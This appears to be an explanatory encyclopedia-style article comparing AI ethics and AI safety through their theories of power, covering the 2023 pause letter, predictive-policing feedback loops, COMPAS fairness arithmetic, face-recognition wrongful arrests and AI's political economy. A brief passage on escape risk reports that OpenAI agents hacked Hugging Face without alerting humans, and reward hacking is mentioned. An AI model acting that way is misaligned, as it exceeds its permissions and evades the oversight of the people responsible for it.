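# Political commitments and theories of power in AI ethics and AI safety

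## The two communities and the political question between them

AI ethics and AI safety are two overlapping communities of researchers and advocates who study the harm that artificial intelligence can do and how to prevent it. People in AI ethics mostly work on problems with systems already in use, such as biased hiring software, surveillance, the treatment of the workers who filter a chatbot's output, and the energy that data centres consume. People in AI safety mostly work on what could happen once AI systems rival or exceed human abilities. Their central worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis.

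Even so, the two communities have quarrelled in public for years, and their members often want different remedies. They disagree partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about politics. People who hold the structural view think AI harms come mainly from lasting social arrangements such as capitalism, racism and colonialism, so remedies must shift power. Others hold the aggregative view and set priorities by adding up expected gains and losses across everyone affected, often including future people. The structural view is common in AI ethics and the aggregative view in AI safety, but plenty of people in each community hold neither.

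The labels are poor. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that "ethics" is an odd name for only one side, because longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, is also a position in moral philosophy. "Safety" is an equally poor name if it leaves out people harmed by a biased police system. Häggström would also drop the popular contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, since many experts now expect the critical advances within years.

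### Where each community came from

AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and fairness, together with critical theory and science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Its two largest conferences, AIES and FAccT, both date from 2018 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*). When a system fails, researchers in this tradition examine the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines around it, and the older inequalities that the arrangement perpetuates. They also ask whose values are meant when they are asked to make an AI system "aligned" with human values.

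AI safety began with philosophical writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than people. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their worries into an engineering agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the intended job, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system on tasks that people cannot easily check. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, has strongly influenced the field. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the movement's approach to AI safety as utilitarian, meaning that it seeks the greatest total benefit from limited resources.

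Relations were already bad before most of the public had heard of either group. Häggström recounts a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

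### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel reached the newspapers in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

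To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They accused the signatories of fearmongering about imaginary digital minds and ignoring existing harms: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the rapid growth of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies that build the systems to the systems themselves.

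The two texts have more in common than their tone suggests. Both demand regulation, watermarking and holding developers responsible. Both say that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions. DAIR (2023) added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money should not make them either. It named people who should have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, content moderators with trauma, and gig workers.

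The two sides differed more in how they explained the laboratories' behaviour. The Future of Life Institute described the laboratories as "locked in" a race, whereas Gebru and her co-authors saw a series of decisions that companies make for profit. If the laboratories cannot stop alone, the sensible remedy is to stop them all together, and their owners' motives matter less. But if they are choosing to race, a six-month halt leaves the same people in charge with the same reasons to start again.

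Critics also asked who gained from the letter. Mitchell told Reuters that it promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute behind it, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Others suspected signatories of trying to shut out competitors. That suspicion fits the pause letter only loosely, because the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the companies with most to protect, had not signed it, as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted, although a rival who wanted time to catch up might well have. It fits somewhat better with the statement about extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety organised later that spring, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called that statement "openly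 regulatory interference", as *Measuring the Machine* records.

Many in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction draws money and political interest away from people whom AI is harming now. This is an empirical claim, and the little evidence that Häggström could find points against it. In a 2023 review, Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after the open letters, though too much else was happening to establish a cause. In a 2023 experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems. Neither study is decisive. A better test would follow the grants of funders who support both kinds of work, before and after a surge of concern about extinction. Even if the complaint were wrong and there were enough money for everyone, the two sides would still disagree about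 why the laboratories behave as they do and who should restrain them.

### Four questions about power

The remaining disagreement is about theories of power. A theory of power over AI explains who holds power over the technology, what keeps them in power, who can change that, and how.

People who hold the structural view have answers more or less built in, because the view is already an account of society. The aggregative view only ranks outcomes and implies nothing about who holds power, so anyone who uses it needs an account of power from elsewhere. Bristow and colleagues describe the account that people commonly associate with AI safety, in which developers have some influence over what AI does to the world, but geopolitics, economics and competition, which no individual controls, partly determine the future. The pause letter contains a version of this account, though it doesn't argue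 from total welfare. The table therefore gives typical answers, drawn from the two 2023 texts and from Bristow and colleagues' description, and individuals often depart from them.

| Question | Structural view | Aggregative view, with the account of power that often accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power over AI? | A few companies and the people who profit from them | The leading laboratories, and perhaps one day AI systems that nobody controls |
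| What keeps them in place? | The profit motive, working through older inequalities of race, class and nation | A competitive race that no laboratory can end alone |
| Who can change that? | The people whom AI harms, and governments that answer to them | Governments, independent experts and the laboratories acting together |
| By what means? | Binding rules on transparency, accountability and labour that move power away from companies | Coordinated pauses, audited safety standards and oversight of computing power |

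Bristow and colleagues find the second row odd. People in AI ethics tend to believe that developers could do a great deal about social problems, which are harder to fix than technical ones, while people in AI safety tend to doubt that developers can solve technical problems in time, even though these depend on developers' own choices. One possible explanation is that each side is judging the developers' situation more than the difficulty of the work. Whether a company could have acted otherwise is partly a factual question. It would help to know whether firms that slowed down on their own lost customers, staff and investors to competitors, and whether they could withstand any losses.

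The dispute is not entirely political. Bristow and colleagues write that one of its roots is arguably disagreement over how likely AI agents are to escape human control. In September 2024 they reported that people in AI ethics generally put that likelihood close to zero for the foreseeable future. That estimate became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when groups of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. An egalitarian can take such an incident as seriously as anyone in AI safety does and still blame the profit motive for it.

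### Results, totals and experts

People in this debate tend to conflate three ideas. Consequentialism is the view that results alone make an act or a rule right or wrong. Aggregation compares results by adding up different people's gains and losses, so that small benefits to many can outweigh a heavy loss to a few. Both concern what counts as a good outcome, whereas technocracy concerns who decides. It is rule-making that gives the main decisions to experts and specialised bodies.

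Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in the research agenda of AI safety, and prioritarian or egalitarian ones in that of AI ethics. But concern for the worst off does not by itself commit anyone to giving up aggregation, the adding up of gains and losses across people. Suppose an automated fraud check takes 10 units of wellbeing from each of 1,000 poor families and gives 0.02 units to each of a million taxpayers. The plain sum is 20,000 units gained against 10,000 lost, so the check should be kept. A prioritarian might count each loss to the families three times because they are worst off. The losses then come to 30,000 and the check should be dropped, but this method also adds up gains and losses.

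These positions also do not settle which institutions to support. In a warehouse where software sets the pace of work and injuries are rising, a strict consequentialist may back a union with the right to bargain over the pace because she concludes that it would prevent more suffering than slower deliveries would cause. An egalitarian who cares above all that workers and owners stand as equals may doubt that a small union could inspect the software, and so prefer a public agency with its own engineers and the power to order changes. They disagree about what would work in that warehouse, and neither has had to give up a principle.

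Politicians mix these elements just as freely. Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, describes AI as a tool of "oligarchs" that threatens working people, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. That is close to a structural diagnosis, but he also wants an immediate pause on AI development until scientists have established clear safety rules, which would let experts make a central decision.

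### How separate the camps are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide by using keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, into safety and ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Co-authorship does not measure anyone's politics, however, and the figure is an incomplete measure of how separately the two fields work, because the same data class 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed.

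Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead compared the subject matter of 3,550 papers. They found that work in AI ethics dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, while work in AI safety dealt more with anticipated risks from what AI systems can do. There was a large overlap on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend collaboration on those shared problems and deliberately leave the reconciling of worldviews to other researchers. That is a reasonable choice for a study of abstracts, but it leaves the political disagreement largely unmeasured.

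Two camps are too few to describe the debate outside universities. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions that NPR produced in September 2026, separates effective altruists from "safetyists" because the former mostly fund safety work, while the latter do it and campaign for regulation. Even this division is uncertain, since the guide puts Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, while Roytburg and Miller treat him as a founder of AI safety. The guide also includes people who reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named that position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet.

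Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen want AI to advance quickly, with little or no regulation, because they expect it to bring large gains in medicine, productivity and living standards. Right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson fear that AI will harm jobs, children and religious life, and they distrust the political power of technology companies.

Right-wing populists can sound a lot like Gebru and her co-authors on the question of who holds power. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* lists the concentration of vast power in "a tiny and unaccountable elite" among their worries. But people who agree about who holds power can still disagree about what to do. In September 2026 Bannon and Sanders appeared at the same conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI and more accountability from the companies. Sanders called for a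 treaty with China to avoid an arms race, while Bannon called for cutting China off from American AI technology.

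## AI as an instrument of racial and carceral power

Sanders and Bannon both blame the people who own AI companies. Several scholars of race and poverty look first at the agencies that use the software, such as police forces, courts and welfare offices. These agencies were sorting people by race and class long before they had computers, and the scholars argue that AI lets them continue while appearing more scientific. Much of this writing concerns carceral power, the power of policing, prisons and the surveillance that serves them. Some of these scholars therefore conclude that making a system more accurate can increase the harm it does.

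### Old institutions with new tools

In *Race after Technology*, Ruha Benjamin recalls growing up in a heavily policed part of Los Angeles, in a "carceral web" that contained some people so that others could feel safe and free. She calls the digital version the New Jim Code, after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. Whiki's *Benjamin 2019*, a page of reading notes, gives her definition as new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but are promoted and seen as more objective than the discriminatory systems of an earlier era. Some designs openly amplify racial hierarchies, and others copy social divisions by ignoring them. In her Data & Society talk, *Race After Technology*, Benjamin also discusses designs meant to fix racial bias that end up doing the opposite.

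Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) traces the history of surveillance back to slavery, when owners branded people and published notices about runaways. Lantern laws in eighteenth-century New York required enslaved people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them. In an interview with Truthout, Browne compares those laws with the lights that police now shine into certain housing projects all night.

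Safiya Noble makes a related argument about search engines. In 2011, the first Google result for "black girls" was a pornographic site. Noble rejects the idea that this was a glitch, because a company that depends on advertising had decided what the public would find first. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks calls modern welfare software a "digital poorhouse" because officials use it to deter poor people from claiming help, to watch how they spend and raise their children, and to punish those who disobey. Cordelia Fine, who reviewed Noble's and Eubanks's books together, says both disrupt what Eubanks calls the "fantasy" that an algorithm could overturn institutions that took centuries to build.

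Whether a police floodlight descends from a lantern law is a matter of interpretation that no experiment can settle. But some of the theory's claims about cause and effect can be tested. The best known is that software that relies on unequal records produces more unequal records.

### The feedback loop

Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so an arrest database partly reflects where they have patrolled. A company trains a model on the database, and the department sends officers where the model predicts crime. The officers find offences partly because they are there to see them. Those offences enter the database and support the next prediction. This can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced, although prejudice may have shaped the first records.

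Eubanks described a feedback loop in welfare in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*. Homeless people answer a survey that scores them for a chance at housing. Those who don't get housing stay on the street, where drinking a beer or storing belongings can lead to prison. The algorithm then counts prison as housing and lowers their score. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same kind of loop in hiring, where a model learns from past hires and its choices become the next round of training data.

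Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics for one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. Imagine an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes where its colour directs, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if he finds a crime. Let n be the number of balls a neighbourhood has and λ the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next new record comes from A is

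n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

when it ought to be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The old records are still in the formula. If crime is equal in both places but A starts with 60 records and B with 40, then 60% of new records will tend to come from A, and the officer never learns that the two are the same. If the rates differ slightly, say 10% and 11%, the process ends with the officer going only to the second neighbourhood.

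Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using arrest records and estimates of drug use from earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Based on the estimated rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of the police, but it ended up with all of them. When the simulation also counted crimes that residents reported, giving them equal weight, the error shrank but didn't disappear.

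One way to correct this is for the department to discard more of the incidents that police discover where they patrol more. If police spend 90% of their days in one neighbourhood, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought the patrols back to roughly the right proportions. But it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction might fail if that assumption is wrong, for example because officers search teenagers in one neighbourhood but not in the other.

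There is less evidence from actual police work. A 2018 randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts chose them, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that the trial didn't examine where police were concentrated after the software had been in use for a long time, when a feedback loop would become visible.

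Their own 300-day simulation of Baltimore compared predictive software with hot-spots policing, the older practice of using simple statistics to send officers where crime has been high. The software was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases it drifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods.

The loop is therefore a real property of these methods, but its size and even its racial direction depend on the city and the data. The older method had similar problems, which counts against blaming algorithms in particular. It counts less against Browne or Benjamin, who blame the institution. A better study would follow a police department for several years and compare its patrols with surveys of crime victims. Reports to the police would not be enough, because people in some areas report less. Semsar and colleagues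 describe a simulation of Bogotá in which software predicted too few hotspots in districts where people report less, whatever the actual crime rate, so residents there would suffer more from neglect than from harassment.

### What a fair score would be

Many reformers respond to bias by measuring it and trying to remove it. In courts they ran into a problem of arithmetic. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk label. Other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the second finding leads directly to the first whenever recorded reoffending differs between the groups:

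FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends according to the records. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who got a low-risk label. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who got a high-risk label.

Take 1,000 people in each of two groups, and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 for both.

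| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffenders (p) | 300 (0.3) | 500 (0.5) |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 210 | 350 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 350 | 583 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 140 of 700 | 233 of 500 |
| False positive rate | 20% | about 47% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups in two respects, yet a person in group B who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as one in group A. If a court requires a false positive rate of 20% for both groups, and wants the label to still imply the same probability of reoffending, the equation implies that the tool must miss 70% of group B's reoffenders instead of 30%.

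In Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants scored by COMPAS had a recorded reoffense. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants high-risk. If that label added twelve months of detention, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants.

A reformer has to pick a fairness criterion, because courts will keep deciding cases, either with some tool or on a judge's hunch. The best choice depends partly on what happens to people who get a high score. Equal false positive rates matter a great deal when a high score means jail, and less when it brings extra help, as it does with some instruments that courts use to reduce risk. Chouldechova thinks balanced error rates are sometimes worth having even if the same score then corresponds to a different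 chance of reoffending in each group.

A structural critic asks how the recorded reoffending rates of 0.3 and 0.5 arose. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups commit a new offence, but police catch half of the offenders in group A and five-sixths of those in group B. The records will then show exactly 0.3 and 0.5. Every criterion in the dispute uses those records, so choosing among the criteria can't reveal or correct the difference in policing. But this example shows only that policing could produce the recorded gap. The gap could also reflect a real difference in reoffending, which poverty or segregation might help cause. Data on offences that police learn about with little help from patrols, such as homicide, would help distinguish between these explanations.

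### Two audits that changed products

The case for reform rests heavily on audits, and two became famous. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin type. The three products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The companies released new versions, and when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested these for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to between about 1.5% and 17%.

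*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an algorithm that picked patients for extra care at a large American hospital, using records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

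The health-care study is close to an ideal case for reformers, but it also supports the structural diagnosis, because unequal access to care had produced the misleading data. Greater accuracy helped Black patients because a high score brought them a nurse and more appointments. It may not help the person scored in a police search, where a high score brings an officer.

### Face recognition since then

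Face recognition has improved a lot, but unevenly. American government tests found that most algorithms performed differently across racial groups, but according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, the top-ranked ones now show very small differences.

All British police forces can search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's facial recognition algorithm and measured how often a search wrongly returned a match. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates as 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, these rates apply to a lower setting of the software, and the number of errors was particularly high for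 Black women.

Police had known for more than a year that their facial recognition technology was biased. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces complained when a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep the biased one. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings. The government then bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

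By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of at least 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after false facial recognition matches. Most were Black. Robert Dillon, one of the exceptions, is White. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that an officer photographed a McDonald's security screen with his phone, and that software rated the blurry image a 93% match for Dillon. That figure measured the software's confidence in the face match, not the probability that Dillon had committed the crime. He lived some 300 miles away. The manager had recognised the suspect as a regular customer, and the suspect had collected an advance order that probably left payment details. According to the lawsuit, police never asked for those details.

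Other recent cases are similar. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in jail over the sale of a stolen car in Florida, though he was at work in North Carolina when it happened, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 over thefts from banks in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her complaint, as reported in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she spent six months in jail and lost her home and car.

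The count of fifteen wrongful arrests is surely too low. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail in 2021 after a bank investigator found her with face recognition. Police left this out of their application for charges, so she learned of it only years later, according to The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’*. Without the number of searches, nobody can calculate an error rate from a count of wrongful arrests or tell whether that rate is falling.

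### Can better accuracy do more harm?

The number of wrongful arrests caused by face recognition depends on how many searches police run, how often a search returns the wrong person, and how often officers act on a match without checking it. Better software returns the wrong person less often, but if it also encourages police to search more or check less, the number of wrongful arrests can still rise. For example, a police force that runs 100,000 searches with an error rate of 1% gets 1,000 wrong matches. If it then buys a system with an error rate of 0.1% and runs 1.5 million searches because the system is more accurate, it gets 1,500 wrong matches.

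Face-recognition searches may be increasing. The Home Office's *Summary* of the British test says the government commissioned the test alongside work to "significantly increase" them. Checking the results may also get harder as the software improves. The software looks for the closest face in a database, and if the culprit isn't there, it may return an innocent lookalike. Police then put that person in a photo line-up for a witness. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, argues that this taints the identification, because the software selects the lookalike for resembling the culprit, while police choose the other faces for resembling the lookalike. Better software with a strict cut-off should return fewer innocent people, but those it does return may be harder for a witness to rule out.

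The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the clearest case. A stranger took pictures of Nick, a supermarket manager, from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Software correctly identified Nick as the man in the pictures, so better face matching would not have helped him. Deputies arrested him without doing the routine work that would have led them to the sender. He spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his two children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees.

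Still, these cases show only that accuracy isn't sufficient to prevent harm, not that harm has risen as accuracy improved. The British evidence partly suggests the opposite, since the version that police rejected would have flagged fewer innocent people. The forces' lobbying supports a narrower claim, that a department under pressure to find suspects may give up accuracy to get more leads. Britain's change to a new algorithm offers a fair test if the Home Office publishes searches, arrests and mistaken arrests by race from before and after the change.

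A deeper version of the argument applies even when face recognition makes no mistakes. If police use it mainly for minor offences in poor neighbourhoods, or to identify protesters, then every correct match furthers the policing that critics object to. Whether that counts as harm depends on what one thinks of the policing, so accuracy tests can't settle it.

### Reform or abolition

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, wants to abolish police surveillance and the police themselves, rather than reform them. Its main example is Operation LASER, under which the Los Angeles police gave individuals risk scores from 2011 to 2019. The coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* says that a fifth of the people police called "chronic offenders" had no previous arrest or police contact, and that nearly half of the targets were Black, in a city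 where fewer than a tenth of residents are.

After a long campaign by the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, the Los Angeles police ended LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur, in 2020. The month they dropped PredPol, they announced a new data-driven framework with "accountability" among its aims. PredPol's maker renamed the product Geolitica and sold it as an accountability tool. The coalition concludes that policing renews itself through reform. It says that two months after a nonprofit proposed public approval of surveillance technology, the police included the idea in a request for $213 million more.

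Critics of abolition can answer that human judgement is biased too, and that a detective's hunch, unlike a program, cannot be tested on a thousand cases. Chouldechova points to a large literature in which data-driven tools are more accurate than professionals, and argues against abandoning them "on the basis of negative headlines". The Baltimore simulation partly supports her. An abolitionist can reply that the city need not choose between a biased officer and a biased program if it could send neither. One flawed model may also guide a whole police force, and people may trust it more than they would a single officer.

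Reformers can also point to the audits, in which outsiders found measurable faults that companies then reduced. But police habits are far harder to change than a company's error rates. Police in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy of treating face recognition only as a source of leads, yet a detective there obtained a warrant for Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, images in the case suggest that Osorio had little in common with the suspect beyond being a Black man with facial hair. He was at work in Nebraska at the time.

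In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match, and that the detective is not automatically immune at this stage. An internal policy that officers can ignore is weak evidence for reform, but the prospect of paying damages may be a stronger incentive to avoid careless arrests. If such arrests become rarer where courts follow this ruling, the coalition's view of reform will look too sweeping.

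The hardest objection for abolitionists is that the people they want to protect may want some kinds of policing. Before the protests of 2015, Black residents of Baltimore complained of heavy surveillance, wrongful arrests, and slow police responses to their calls for help. Police pulled back after the protests, and homicides and shootings rose, though Semsar and colleagues note that looting of drugs may also have contributed. Someone who lives near the shootings may want fewer pat-downs and more detectives, and a good face-recognition lead could help solve a murder there.

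The coalition would rather build up health care, meals, education and community self-defence outside the state's control. Whether those can replace what police do for victims of violence is partly an empirical question. Los Angeles provides poor evidence, because the city immediately adopted another data programme and the pandemic disrupted crime and policing in the same months. Both sides would learn more from a city that gave up such a tool today and spent the money on services its poorest districts had asked for, as long as somebody counted victims as well as arrests.

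## AI as a product of capitalism and colonial extraction

Police forces and welfare offices buy most of their software, and many structural critics think the sellers matter more than the buyers. These critics draw on political economy, the study of how ownership and politics shape each other. They argue that a few companies own what anyone needs to build and sell AI, so those companies decide what it is for and favour whatever keeps them profitable. Some critics go further and say that the industry takes data and cheap labour from poorer countries much as colonial powers took land and crops.

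### Who owns the supply chain

To sell an AI product, a company needs chips, data centres, a trained model and a way to reach customers. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the computing power as cloud services. Google and Meta collect data from billions of users, and Microsoft can add an assistant to office software people already use. In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) observed that start-ups that once seemed likely to disrupt the tech giants now depended on them. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. In 2023 the giants supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI.

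Brennan and colleagues argue that cloud companies have more control over the businesses that depend on them than an electricity supplier has over a bakery, because cloud companies also sell AI models, make their services hard to leave, and steer their partners' future products onto the same cloud. The consultancy Deloitte, for instance, works for governments and has a partnership with Google Cloud, so it can add Google's Gemini model to a government system more easily than a rival's.

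Ownership also affects which kinds of AI attract money. Since about 2012 researchers have improved models largely by making them bigger, which suits companies that own a lot of computers. Brennan and colleagues point out that the AI tools that had done most for medical research and patients by mid-2025, including image classifiers that help doctors detect cancer, were not large language models.

The public helps pay for data centres through tax exemptions. Indiana exempts them from sales tax on electricity for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7%. A 1,000-megawatt data centre there would spend about $493 million a year on power, so the state would give up roughly $34 million a year, or $1.7 billion over fifty years. States offer such deals because companies say they will otherwise build elsewhere. Yet the Microsoft executive responsible for choosing sites told The New York Times that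 they could not think of a decision based on tax incentives. Some of the companies' power may therefore come from threats that they would not carry out and that states have not tested.

Brennan and colleagues also described the industry as a bubble with no profitable uses in sight. That description now looks wrong, at least as far as customers are concerned. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Revenue isn't profit, but customers who pay that much presumably find the product useful. The claim about concentrated ownership doesn't depend on there being a bubble, and strong sales make it more important, if anything.

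A better objection is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download and adapt, so nobody has to accept a model on Google's terms. But users still need chips to run these models. Governments could fairly test the claim that owners decide AI's purposes by giving independent research groups large amounts of computing power. If those groups built much the same chatbots, ownership would explain less than the critics think.

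In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford traces AI's supply chain to a lithium mine in Nevada. She calls AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" because it consists of minerals, energy and a great deal of human labour, and she thinks it mostly serves people who already hold power. In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff says that researchers who measure bias provide a free service to the industry. He would rather they asked who profits from a system and whom it exploits.

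That seems unfair to the 2019 hospital audit, which showed how to give sick Black patients a better chance of extra care. But the auditors started with a product that a company had already decided to sell. Mühlhoff wants the public to help make that decision.

### The comparison with colonialism

Mühlhoff also calls AI an extension of historical colonialism. The best-known version of this idea is data colonialism, from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies treat the details of people's lives as colonisers treated land, as a raw material there to be collected. They compare a website's terms of service to the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. Both texts serve to make the taking lawful, though almost nobody subject to them can follow them.

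Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac are more concerned with power relations that outlived the empires, which scholars call coloniality. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), written while Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in elections in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker. They also object that rich countries write most AI ethics guidelines. Their proposed remedies include "reverse tutelage", in which developers learn from the communities they usually instruct.

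In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao argues that OpenAI and its rivals resemble empires because they claim resources that aren't theirs, exploit labour, dominate the production of knowledge, and justify all this as a mission to benefit humanity.

These writers liken the AI industry to colonialism because both involve appropriation, dependency and rules made elsewhere. Companies take artists' pictures and strangers' messages without meaningful consent. A dependent country sells cheap labor to foreign companies, which can leave, and buys the finished product from them. The workers can't vote out the foreign head offices and governments that make the rules.

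Dependency was easy to see in Nairobi in 2026. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) tells the story of Grace, who worked nights for the outsourcing company Sama, training Meta's AI systems. In February, a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate footage. Grace says Meta emptied the workers' task queues that same night. In April, after Meta gave notice that it was ending its engagement in Nairobi, Sama announced that it was laying off Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues.

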